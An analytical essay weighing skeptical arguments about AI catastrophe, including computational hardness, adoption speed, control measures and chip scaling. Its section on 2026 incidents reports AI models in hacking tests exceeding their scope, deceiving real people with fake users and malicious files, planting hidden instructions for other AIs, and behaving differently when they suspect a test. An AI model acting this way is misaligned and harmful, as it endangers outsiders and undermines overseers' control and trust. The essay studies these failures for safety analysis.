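The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the same objection without relying on human character. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he accepts that superintelligence may come fairly soon but doubts that it would have the power to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things to serve its purposes.

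Lee finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can reliably give an AI good goals because some processes are too complex to predict "no matter how clever you are". Their example is evolution, which gave peacocks long tails that nobody could have foreseen. If they are right, Lee says, this complexity should also limit a superintelligence that designs organisms, fights battles or tries to swing elections. It would have to run experiments to check its predictions, and experiments are slow and often go wrong.

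This argument is strong against the one-week estimate but weaker against the general idea that AI could speed up biology, because useful prediction doesn't require complete understanding. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, though nobody fully understands cells. Better predictions mean fewer failed experiments, even if some experiments remain necessary.

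Lee also thinks chess has misled people about what intelligence can do. Chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small advantage in skill decides the game. A rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb were more intelligent than the politicians they worked for, but the politicians stayed in charge because enriching the uranium took a government's resources. A person losing to a chess computer can also run a second copy and follow its advice. Lee therefore asks whether the best AI would be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best AI.

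That question is a useful correction to stories in which a single AI faces unaided humans. The answer depends on whether rival labs stay close behind and whether the second-best AI gives honest advice, and Lee can't guarantee either. Rival labs are less likely to keep up if AI begins to improve itself quickly. If both systems were trained in similar ways, they might have similar faults.

### Problems that are hard for any mind

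Another argument is that thinking itself has limits. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay by someone who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, objects that people discussing superintelligence usually assume it has godlike powers of computation and then argue about how it would affect the physical world. But some problems appear to be hard for every possible computer. Examples include finding the shortest route that visits a list of cities and returns to the start, and choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed solution to such a problem meets a given target, but no known method can quickly find a solution in every case.

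Trying every possibility soon becomes hopeless. A computer testing a billion round trips a second would need about two years to check the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ trips through 20 cities, and 140 trillion years to do the same for 30. A more intelligent machine could use a better method, but probably not one that is fast for every list of cities. Here the essay relies on the same unproved belief about NP as van Rooij and her colleagues did. It also suggests that engineers could use such problems to confine AI, much as cryptographers use them to keep messages secret.

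Guerzhoy's objection to van Rooij's proof applies here too, since the problems that come up in practice may be easier than the worst case. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points, because their method exploited patterns in that particular problem. Delivery companies need only a good route, not the shortest one. An AI competing with people wouldn't need perfect plans, since people face the same hard problems with slower brains. The comparison with cryptography has a similar weakness. Criminals who steal encrypted data look for badly written software or a careless employee, and rarely solve the mathematical problem. A box made of hard problems would also depend on software and employees.

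Computational hardness is a good argument against the claim that a superintelligence would be all-powerful, but it is little help in judging whether an AI could outdo a government, because no theorem establishes how hard that is.

### Borrowed arms and legs

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* grants most of the engineering objection but still argues that AI could be dangerous. The essay assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that AI can't improve itself much, and that it persuades people no better than the most skilled human con artist. The AI's only advantages are speed, an excellent memory and superior planning. But it would not have to build anything at first, because it could work through people and would need robots only later.

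The author agrees with Cantrill that an AI depends on its surroundings. An AI in a small data center in the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, could accomplish very little. The danger comes from a society in which strangers can rent computing power and people deal with one another through screens. The author concludes that people could improve their odds in a conflict with AI by making society harder to attack. He or she assumes that someone has given the AI a destructive goal and that safety research has failed, so the essay supports step 5 but gives no reason to believe steps 3 and 4.

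An AI that needed people to run its power stations and repair its chips would have a strong reason to keep them alive until machines could replace them. The difficulty of building those machines is therefore a better argument against sudden extinction than against a loss of control. An AI that directed people through money and influence could hold a great deal of power while they did all the physical work.

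### Cantrill's claim after the code rewrites of 2026

When Cantrill spoke in 2023, AI models could write short programs but could not keep working on a large one. By 2026 they could. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

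GitHub, which hosts software projects, did something similar with the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work using AI agents, with some help from a team. He said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the same job would once have taken a team a year or two.

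Finishing jobs like these requires working through many errors, finding their causes and trying again. The agents did this, whether or not they have anything like willpower. That is strong evidence against Cantrill's view that only people can persist in engineering. It is weaker evidence against his claim about autonomy, since an engineer chose and supervised each project.

In Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method, both models persisted but were not always rigorous, partly repeating nearly identical runs until they got a lucky score. Cantrill's engineers could not have succeeded that way, because a network card that starts correctly by luck will fail again in a customer's building.

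The rewrites also leave the physical half of his argument untested. An agent that moves a program to a new language can compare its version with a working original and find out within minutes if a change has broken something. Oxide's engineers had no working original, the documents they relied on were wrong, and each experiment could mean soldering a wire onto a board. When a supplier fitted the wrong part to a batch of boards, the engineers found the mistake in about 80 minutes, but then people had to rework 1,200 boards in 96 hours. A faster thinker might have found the mistake sooner but would have saved almost none of the rework time.

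AI seems much more capable of doing the software side of such work. Both of the main faults Cantrill describes were caused by a few missing instructions, one to send a message and the other to repeat a reset, and agents can already write such instructions. A fair test would be to give an agent a new circuit board that doesn't start, a set of measuring instruments and a technician who does whatever it asks. If it found the fault as quickly as Oxide's team did, its lack of a body would matter only as long as no person or robot would help it. Factories would still take years to build, so an AI that needed new ones to become more capable would have to wait.

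## AI as ordinary technology

Cantrill argued that the physical world would slow an AI down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society would too, because hospitals, companies and governments take years to trust a new technology with anything important. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, argues that AI is powerful software that people can manage much as they have managed other technologies. They use "normal" even for major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough, so they mainly reject step 5 of the argument. They also think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent.

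### Why a better model changes little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages in the development and use of a technology that people often treat as one. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an editor that writes code. People and firms decide whether to adopt those products. Finally, use of the products spreads as organizations change how they work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. When factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

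Test scores mostly measure the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests memorized law far more than the skills of a practicing lawyer. The health records company Epic sold a program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection. When outside researchers checked it at a university hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

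Adoption is slowest where mistakes are costly. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle, in which better cars collect better data, but this has taken more than two decades because safety limits how much driving a company can risk in each round. Some arithmetic shows how severe that limit can be. If a car has probability p of a fatal crash on each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is

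(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are at least that safe. A hundred cars driving 100,000 miles a year each would take 30 years. Companies can learn faster from more common events, such as injuries, and they can buy more cars. But a programmer can check a suggested line of code in seconds.

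### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think how dangerous an AI is depends on its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Like Chollet, they think people's power comes mostly from accumulated tools and knowledge, so an AI could also be very capable and have little power. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep a very capable AI from becoming powerful, so they try to make sure it would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will work and would rather keep AI from gaining power.

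They suggest methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can test a system before release, and monitoring software can alert a person if the system behaves oddly. A circuit breaker can stop the system when it crosses a set threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. The rule of "least privilege" gives a program access only to what its task requires. They expect companies to do much of this without being told to, because a badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

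They also expect organizations to remove dangerous systems early. Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch paper clips from a store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. This is a sensible answer to Bostrom's paper clip story as long as failures show up while the stakes are small. But this process gives no protection against a system that behaves well only when it can tell that people are checking.

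Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. They accept that chess is an exception, since a human partner adds almost nothing to a chess program, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Mathematics may now be another exception, because OpenAI's model solved many mathematical problems from a single prompt. But a proof gives an AI no power over anyone, so the prediction about persuasion matters more for safety.

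### Resilience instead of restriction

Governments can respond to dangerous AI by restricting who has it, for instance by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker would try to harm. Under this approach, a government would guard against AI-assisted bioterrorism by controlling access to dangerous materials, and against hacking by helping people find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them.

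Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to nonproliferation is that it won't last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, while the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread. The UK AI Security Institute has since published evidence that supports this objection. It found that recent downloadable models were as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But a shorter gap also leaves defenders less time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if a few companies controlled all powerful AI, a single leak or flaw could affect everyone.

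In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. They explained that the two views rest on different arguments. Slow adoption protects jobs for a while, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because criminals can use AI to attack a hospital or bank that hasn't adopted it. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each advance, and on how much governments invest in defense. They admit that governments have been reluctant to invest.

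They still oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which tend to act on predicted harms, restrict companies that haven't caused the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. But they consider some interventions more extraordinary than others, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time.

The theory has also changed a little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded that the word "normal" had confused readers and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. They maintained that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. Narayanan was more cautious in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He called the framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement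 causes a sudden break with the past, though he denied that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone who finds an intelligence explosion plausible therefore can't use the July version of the framework to dismiss it.

### Jet engines and dinosaurs

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe. They refined the engines over decades without starting from a general theory of jet safety, and passengers now cross oceans on planes with only two of them. In May 2024, after a leading safety researcher left OpenAI, LeCun wrote on X that urgent calls to control AI smarter than people were like calls in 1925 for safety rules for airliners that carry hundreds of people at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have known what to fix in 1925 because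 the jet engine did not exist yet.

LeCun has also proposed systems that would choose actions by searching for those that achieve an objective without breaking built-in constraints. This would help if engineers wrote the right constraints, but the boat race shows how easily people specify something other than what they want.

The comparison with jets assumes that engineers survive each failure and learn from it. That was true of jet engines, since even a terrible crash left other engineers alive to study the wreckage. A dangerous AI might leave no engineers alive, and it might also hide its faults from inspectors, which a jet engine cannot do. LeCun's argument that it is too early to work on safety is also weaker now that engineers have AI agents to test, even if he is right that today's language models won't lead to human-level AI.

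Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks AI companies can't build superintelligence but are creating danger by trying. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, a day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. Newport replied that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough to achieve it. He described recursive self-improvement as a way to discuss science fiction without dealing with technical details.

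But he took the July break-in at Hugging Face seriously. He blamed OpenAI for giving a common technology dangerous features, removing its restrictions and releasing many copies into a poorly secured environment to do well on a hacking test. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He argued that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He wants outside intervention because he doesn't expect these companies to reform themselves.

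Newport's account of the companies is more convincing than his forecast. He says many key innovations are missing but doesn't name them. In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, a claim that the large rewrites of 2026 have made out of date. The essay also compared safety researchers to someone giving a talk on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* without explaining how anyone would clone one. A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that somebody should be working on fences if thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the animal and many expected to succeed within 20 years.

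Newport's criticism of the companies doesn't depend on his forecast. If he is wrong and superintelligence is possible, a race that makes companies careless is even more dangerous, so proponents have at least as much reason as he does to want stricter rules for testing.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Newport thinks people should expect "cyber mayhem" more than catastrophe. Others complain that the fear of catastrophe draws attention away from problems AI already causes. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public debate about AI that September, and argued that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern. Swoboda and colleagues had found little support for the related claim that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, but whether such talk distracts people from existing problems is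 a separate question that researchers can test.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

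That is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, editors and foundations, whose time and money are limited. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald, who works on AI policy, examined policy, internet searches and the funding of groups that work on present harms. He found no clear sign of distraction from those harms after talk of extinction surged in 2023. But ChatGPT had drawn attention to every question about AI, so present harms might have received even more attention without that talk. A better test would track what a legislature or newspaper drops when a story about extinction breaks.

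### When the maker is also the user

People who worry about superintelligence say AI differs from ordinary technology mainly because an AI agent that meets an obstacle often tries another route, whereas a blown fuse stops the current in a power line. Engineers can test a bridge against known loads, but an agent searching for solutions can behave in ways its testers never considered. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control would still help, but people would have to design them for a system that may look for gaps in them.

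Proponents also dispute the claim that adoption will be slow. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's claims, including this one and the claim that control is enough without alignment. Adoption is fastest in the AI industry, where an intelligence explosion would begin. Epic had to sell its sepsis program to hospitals, but a lab that trains a better coding model can use it to work on the next model the same day, and OpenAI's staff already work with unreleased models.

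Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research already relies heavily on AI, and they expect that reliance to keep growing gradually. They also point out that some knowledge, such as whether a drug works, requires experiments on people, which society will let researchers speed up only so far. The need for such experiments is a good reason to expect slow change in medicine, but it does little to slow research on AI itself, where the bottleneck is more likely to be computing power.

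Their 2025 guide also holds that risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than while they develop it. In 2026, however, several models affected outsiders during tests.

### What models did in 2026

In July AISI had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, which Christiano described, the agent invented a user to vouch for malicious code. Agents also sent real people messages and files meant to get them to run such code, and one tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems, according to SecurityBrief UK. AISI said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

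Other developers had incidents similar to the break-in at Hugging Face. Scientific American reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Anthropic identified four incidents in hacking tests built by the same evaluation partner, and a scan of its transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

Skeptics can explain much of this as careless engineering. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. AISI had also set up the task wrongly, leaving no apparent solution, and it said this pushed the models toward more extreme methods. It had not told the models to leave real people alone because, as Cyber Daily quotes it, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". In Anthropic's four incidents, testers had told Claude that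 it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failures differed but that nobody had been monitoring the tests. AISI then tightened its security and monitoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Proponents reply that poor containment explains how a model reached real people but not why it deceived them. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer who commented on the case for SecurityBrief UK, said that "AI went rogue" was the wrong description, because the deception was a by-product of pursuing a goal. He meant to correct alarmist accounts, but his explanation is very close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

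Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulations to test whether the model had misunderstood its situation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. Models from other companies gave similar results.

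These replays make an innocent mistake a less likely explanation, though they don't rule it out. The model concluded that the people in the replays were simulated, which was correct even if its reasoning was bad, but the same conclusion was wrong in July. An agent that so easily persuades itself that nobody will get hurt is dangerous whether or not it is sincere.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

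Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. By contrast, AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. So far, then, more capable models have not consistently behaved better or worse.

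The two explanations lead to different predictions about what researchers should see next:

| Observation | If the cause is careless engineering | If people are starting to lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks with clear limits and live monitoring | Violations almost disappear | Violations continue |
| More capable models under the same rules | Violations become rarer or stay level | Violations become more common or harder to detect |
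| Models that don't suspect a test | They behave as they do in tests | They behave worse than in tests |
| A task that people have finished or canceled | The model stops | The model tries to keep its access or prevent a shutdown |

Researchers could start on the first two comparisons now by repeating AISI's exercise with a working task and an explicit ban on contacting outsiders. The third is harder because a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them in its output. Researchers could compare the model's behavior in tests with records of ordinary use, or suppress the internal activity associated with detecting a test and see whether its behavior changes.

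The fourth comparison is the most relevant to takeover. The actions in AISI's test appear to have served only the task, so they don't show an agent seeking power for later use. If a model kept trying to hold on to stolen access after its task had ended, careless test design would no longer be enough to explain its behavior.

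## The claim that computer chips have stopped improving, December 2025 to December 2026

Tim Dettmers is one of the few skeptics who have made forecasts that anyone can check within a couple of years. He is best known for methods that store an AI model's numbers in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, so he knows chips far better than most people who write about superintelligence. On December 10, 2025, a decade after he estimated how much computation a brain performs, he published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argued that AI chips no longer improve in any way that matters, that superintelligence is a "fantasy", and that developers could keep scaling up their models for one or two more years, the first of which has now passed.

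### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Dettmers starts from the principle that "computation is physical". A processor has to combine nearby numbers and fetch others from farther away. Smaller transistors have made combining numbers very efficient but have helped much less with fetching them, because data still has to travel along wires, which have hardly improved in a decade.

Dettmers's example is the cache, a small memory on the chip that holds data the processor will probably need again soon. Processors usually have several levels of cache. L1 sits right next to the arithmetic circuits, while L2 and L3 are larger, farther away and slower, even though all three use the same technology. On a flat chip, a memory with four times the capacity takes up four times the area, so it is twice as wide and data in its far corner must travel twice as far. He says the cost of moving data grows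 with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay along a bare wire, but designers put amplifiers along long wires so that the delay grows more nearly in proportion to length.

Chips can now do arithmetic far faster than they can read numbers from memory. The H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers but reads only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory, so it could do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When a simple language model writes for one user, the chip has to read every number in the model for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each number takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one operation per byte and more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

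If the chip handles 300 users at once, it can read each number once for all of them and keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Dettmers points out that this is one reason large models are cheap to run only for companies with many customers. He also says that a manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but the memory could not supply them with data fast enough.

He also claims that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, is "close to physically optimal" because it combines nearby and distant information in about the simplest way possible. He gives no calculation for this. Even if he is right, a design can move data efficiently and still learn very little from each example, and language models need far more words than people do to learn to talk.

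He also thinks human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. If so, this limit comes from pregnancy and would not apply to a data center, which can buy more electricity.

### Equal steps at rising prices

The second part of Dettmers's argument is a rule that "linear progress needs exponential resources", meaning that each equal step forward takes several times the resources of the one before. Physicists once made discoveries alone and now need colliders that cost billions. Dettmers says the same is true of ideas, because most new ideas in a field refine old ones and add little to them. Thorstad had used similar evidence against an intelligence explosion.

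According to Dettmers, AI escaped this rule for years because chips improved exponentially, so developers could buy exponentially more computation for roughly linear increases in cost. Once chips stop improving, he argues, the cost must grow exponentially, and scaling soon becomes unaffordable.

His account of the past is wrong. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At those rates, the cost of training grows by

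5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year,

close to the 3.5 that Epoch reports. Developers were already paying exponentially more while chips were improving. If chips stopped improving, the cost would grow fivefold a year instead. After three years it would be 125 times as high. With chips improving at the recent rate, it would take four years to get there.

Dettmers is right that scaling at this pace can't last long. If the cost of a training run grows 3.4 times a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would be followed in five years by one that costs about $430 billion. But better chips would only delay the limit, so his forecast depends less on whether chips have stopped improving than he suggests.

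### Gains that happen only once

Dettmers says that GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each gave a large gain but can't give it again:

| Feature | Where the gain came from |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | Half as much data to move as with 32-bit numbers |
| Tensor cores | Circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once |
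| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor |
| Circuits for moving blocks of data | The next block arrives while the chip is still working on the last |
| 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers | Two further halvings of the data |

Number formats are Dettmers's strongest example. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. He has studied which formats work best, and concluded that any further change would trade speed against memory. He expected some remaining gains from better memory, packaging and the design of whole racks of chips, but thought the improvements to racks would run out in 2026 or 2027.

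The problem with this argument is that chips have always improved through changes that work only once. Engineers could make each move to a smaller transistor only once, but for decades they kept finding another. To show that progress is over, Dettmers would have to show that no more such changes can be found. His research supports that conclusion for number formats but not for chips as a whole, and Ho and colleagues estimate that even ordinary silicon is far from its limit.

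### Robots and philosophers

The essay's title depends on a demanding definition of AGI. Dettmers requires it to do everything people do, including physical work. He thinks robots will have little effect because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, factories have already automated what is worth automating, and most of the remaining tasks aren't worth the money. By his definition, an AI that could do every office job in the world would not be AGI if it couldn't do physical work. Such an AI could still be dangerous, because if it sought power, it could pay people to do the physical work.

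Dettmers rejects superintelligence for a different reason. He argues that each further improvement would take exponentially more resources, however clever a machine was, so the machine would fill gaps in what AI can do without pushing the frontier forward. He says it also couldn't do much to speed up the development, manufacturing and testing of new memory chips. The point about memory chips is persuasive, but the general argument is weaker because he doesn't consider that AI might add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

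Dettmers blames the idea of runaway self-improvement on philosophers at Oxford who treated intelligence as something abstract, and on people around San Francisco who repeated it to one another. This isn't quite fair, since Good was a statistician and the philosophers Chalmers and Carlsmith both took physical limits seriously. Dettmers has a stronger objection to stories in which an AI redesigns its own hardware over a weekend, because somebody would have to manufacture the new hardware. But the newer models of an intelligence explosion assume that AI improves its software on a fixed stock of chips.

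### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied within a week. He leads the group at the computing company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. According to Together AI's summary of his case, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), leading developers often use only about 20% of their chips' rated speed when they train a model, and often less than 10% during inference, when they run the finished model. Fu also said that the models of late 2025 were a "lagging indicator", because developers had trained them on older chips and had barely begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 new ones.

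Raising training utilization from 20% to about 40%, which some earlier large runs reached, would double the work the same chips do. Training with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which Fu also recommends, could roughly double it again, for a realistic total of about four times. No large training run gets near 100% utilization, which would give five times the work, or about ten times with 4-bit numbers.

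These savings are large, but like the features on Dettmers's list, they can happen only once. Since training computation has been growing fivefold a year, a fourfold gain would cover about ten months of growth and a tenfold gain about 17 months. Fu shows that AI had not reached a hardware limit in 2025, but not that scaling can continue for long.

For inference, going from below 10% to full use would be a gain of more than ten times. Much of that gain is out of reach because the arithmetic circuits sit idle until data arrives from memory, the problem Dettmers described. Software can recover part of the loss. For example, a small model can predict the next several tokens and the large model can check them all together, so the large model's weights are read once for several tokens.

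Fu's strongest point was about old hardware. Epoch AI estimates that about 79% of spending on AI chips went to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation by the last quarter of 2025, up from about 20% a year earlier. Most of those chips were too new to have affected the models Dettmers was judging.

In January 2026 the two men discussed their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast. They agreed more than the essays' titles suggest, as both thought that AI matters when people find it useful and it spreads through the economy. Dettmers advised people to "use agents or be left behind". Fu said that agents, if managed like interns, could already help write GPU kernels, which he considered one of the hardest jobs in programming.

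He had explained this in an essay that month, after eight months of trying to automate his own work. He concluded that "more than 90% of code and text should be written by agents", but he didn't think agents suited every job. He built a system to handle his email and improved it repeatedly, then timed himself and found that plain Gmail was faster. He also expects people to keep directing agents, because limited computing power would force even an agent capable of any task to leave some undone at any given time.

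Dettmers doubts AGI but expects AI to do most of the world's writing and programming. If that includes most of the code for AI research, some of the incremental improvements he predicts could come faster, even on existing chips.

### How chips changed from 2018 to 2026

Epoch's measure of chip performance suits this dispute well. It multiplies the number of operations a second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets no credit. That removes most of the benefit of the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The table gives this measure per dollar, adjusted for inflation, along with each chip's energy efficiency:

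| Nvidia chip | Released | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Trillion 16-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | about 0.25 | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.8 in 2023, 1.0 in 2025 | 1.4 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The prices used for the table are Epoch's, except for the V100, whose figure is a rough estimate based on a price of about $10,000. The last column uses Nvidia's published speeds and power ratings.

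Dettmers was wrong to say that performance per dollar peaked in 2018. A dollar spent on a GB200 buys about seven times as much performance as one spent on a V100, the leading chip that year. His claim would have looked better in early 2024. Epoch found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year, before Dettmers published, as buyers switched to Blackwell.

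The evidence on energy efficiency supports Dettmers more. The last two generations of chips have improved much more slowly than the trend described in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024). On 16-bit arithmetic, the GB200 does about 50% more work per joule than the H100, and the GB300 is slightly worse than the GB200. The GB300's main advantage is faster 4-bit arithmetic, the last format on Dettmers's list.

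Dettmers could also object that Epoch uses manufacturers' specified speeds, which he considers close to meaningless if memory can't keep up. Epoch acknowledges that real performance can differ substantially from these speeds. In November 2026 it introduced an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second removes the effect of buying more chips. Each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so the part of the hardware that Dettmers considers the bottleneck improved faster than the arithmetic did.

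Nvidia released its newest generation of chips, Vera Rubin, in 2026. The company said in July that a rack of these chips produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 version and cuts the cost per token by about 90% (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). These are Nvidia's own figures, and buyers with other workloads may see smaller gains.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*. Having 1.6 times as many transistors can't by itself explain the tenfold gain in the article's title, so most of the gain must come from faster memory, number formats, better links between chips, and software. Nvidia aimed its improvements at everything "from the GPU to the rack", in the words of a headline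 by Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Dettmers had predicted that the remaining gains would come from racks, though his essay doesn't suggest that he expected anything close to a tenfold gain. He also predicted that these gains would soon run out, which can't be tested until the generation after Rubin.

### How much better the models became

In the Twitter thread that led to the essay, Dettmers suggested that Google's then-latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, a suggestion that looks badly wrong a year later.

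The clearest evidence comes from paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

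The new models still fail at most of these projects. In the same month, Epoch tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The freelance projects are also all digital, so they don't test the physical half of Dettmers's definition of AGI.

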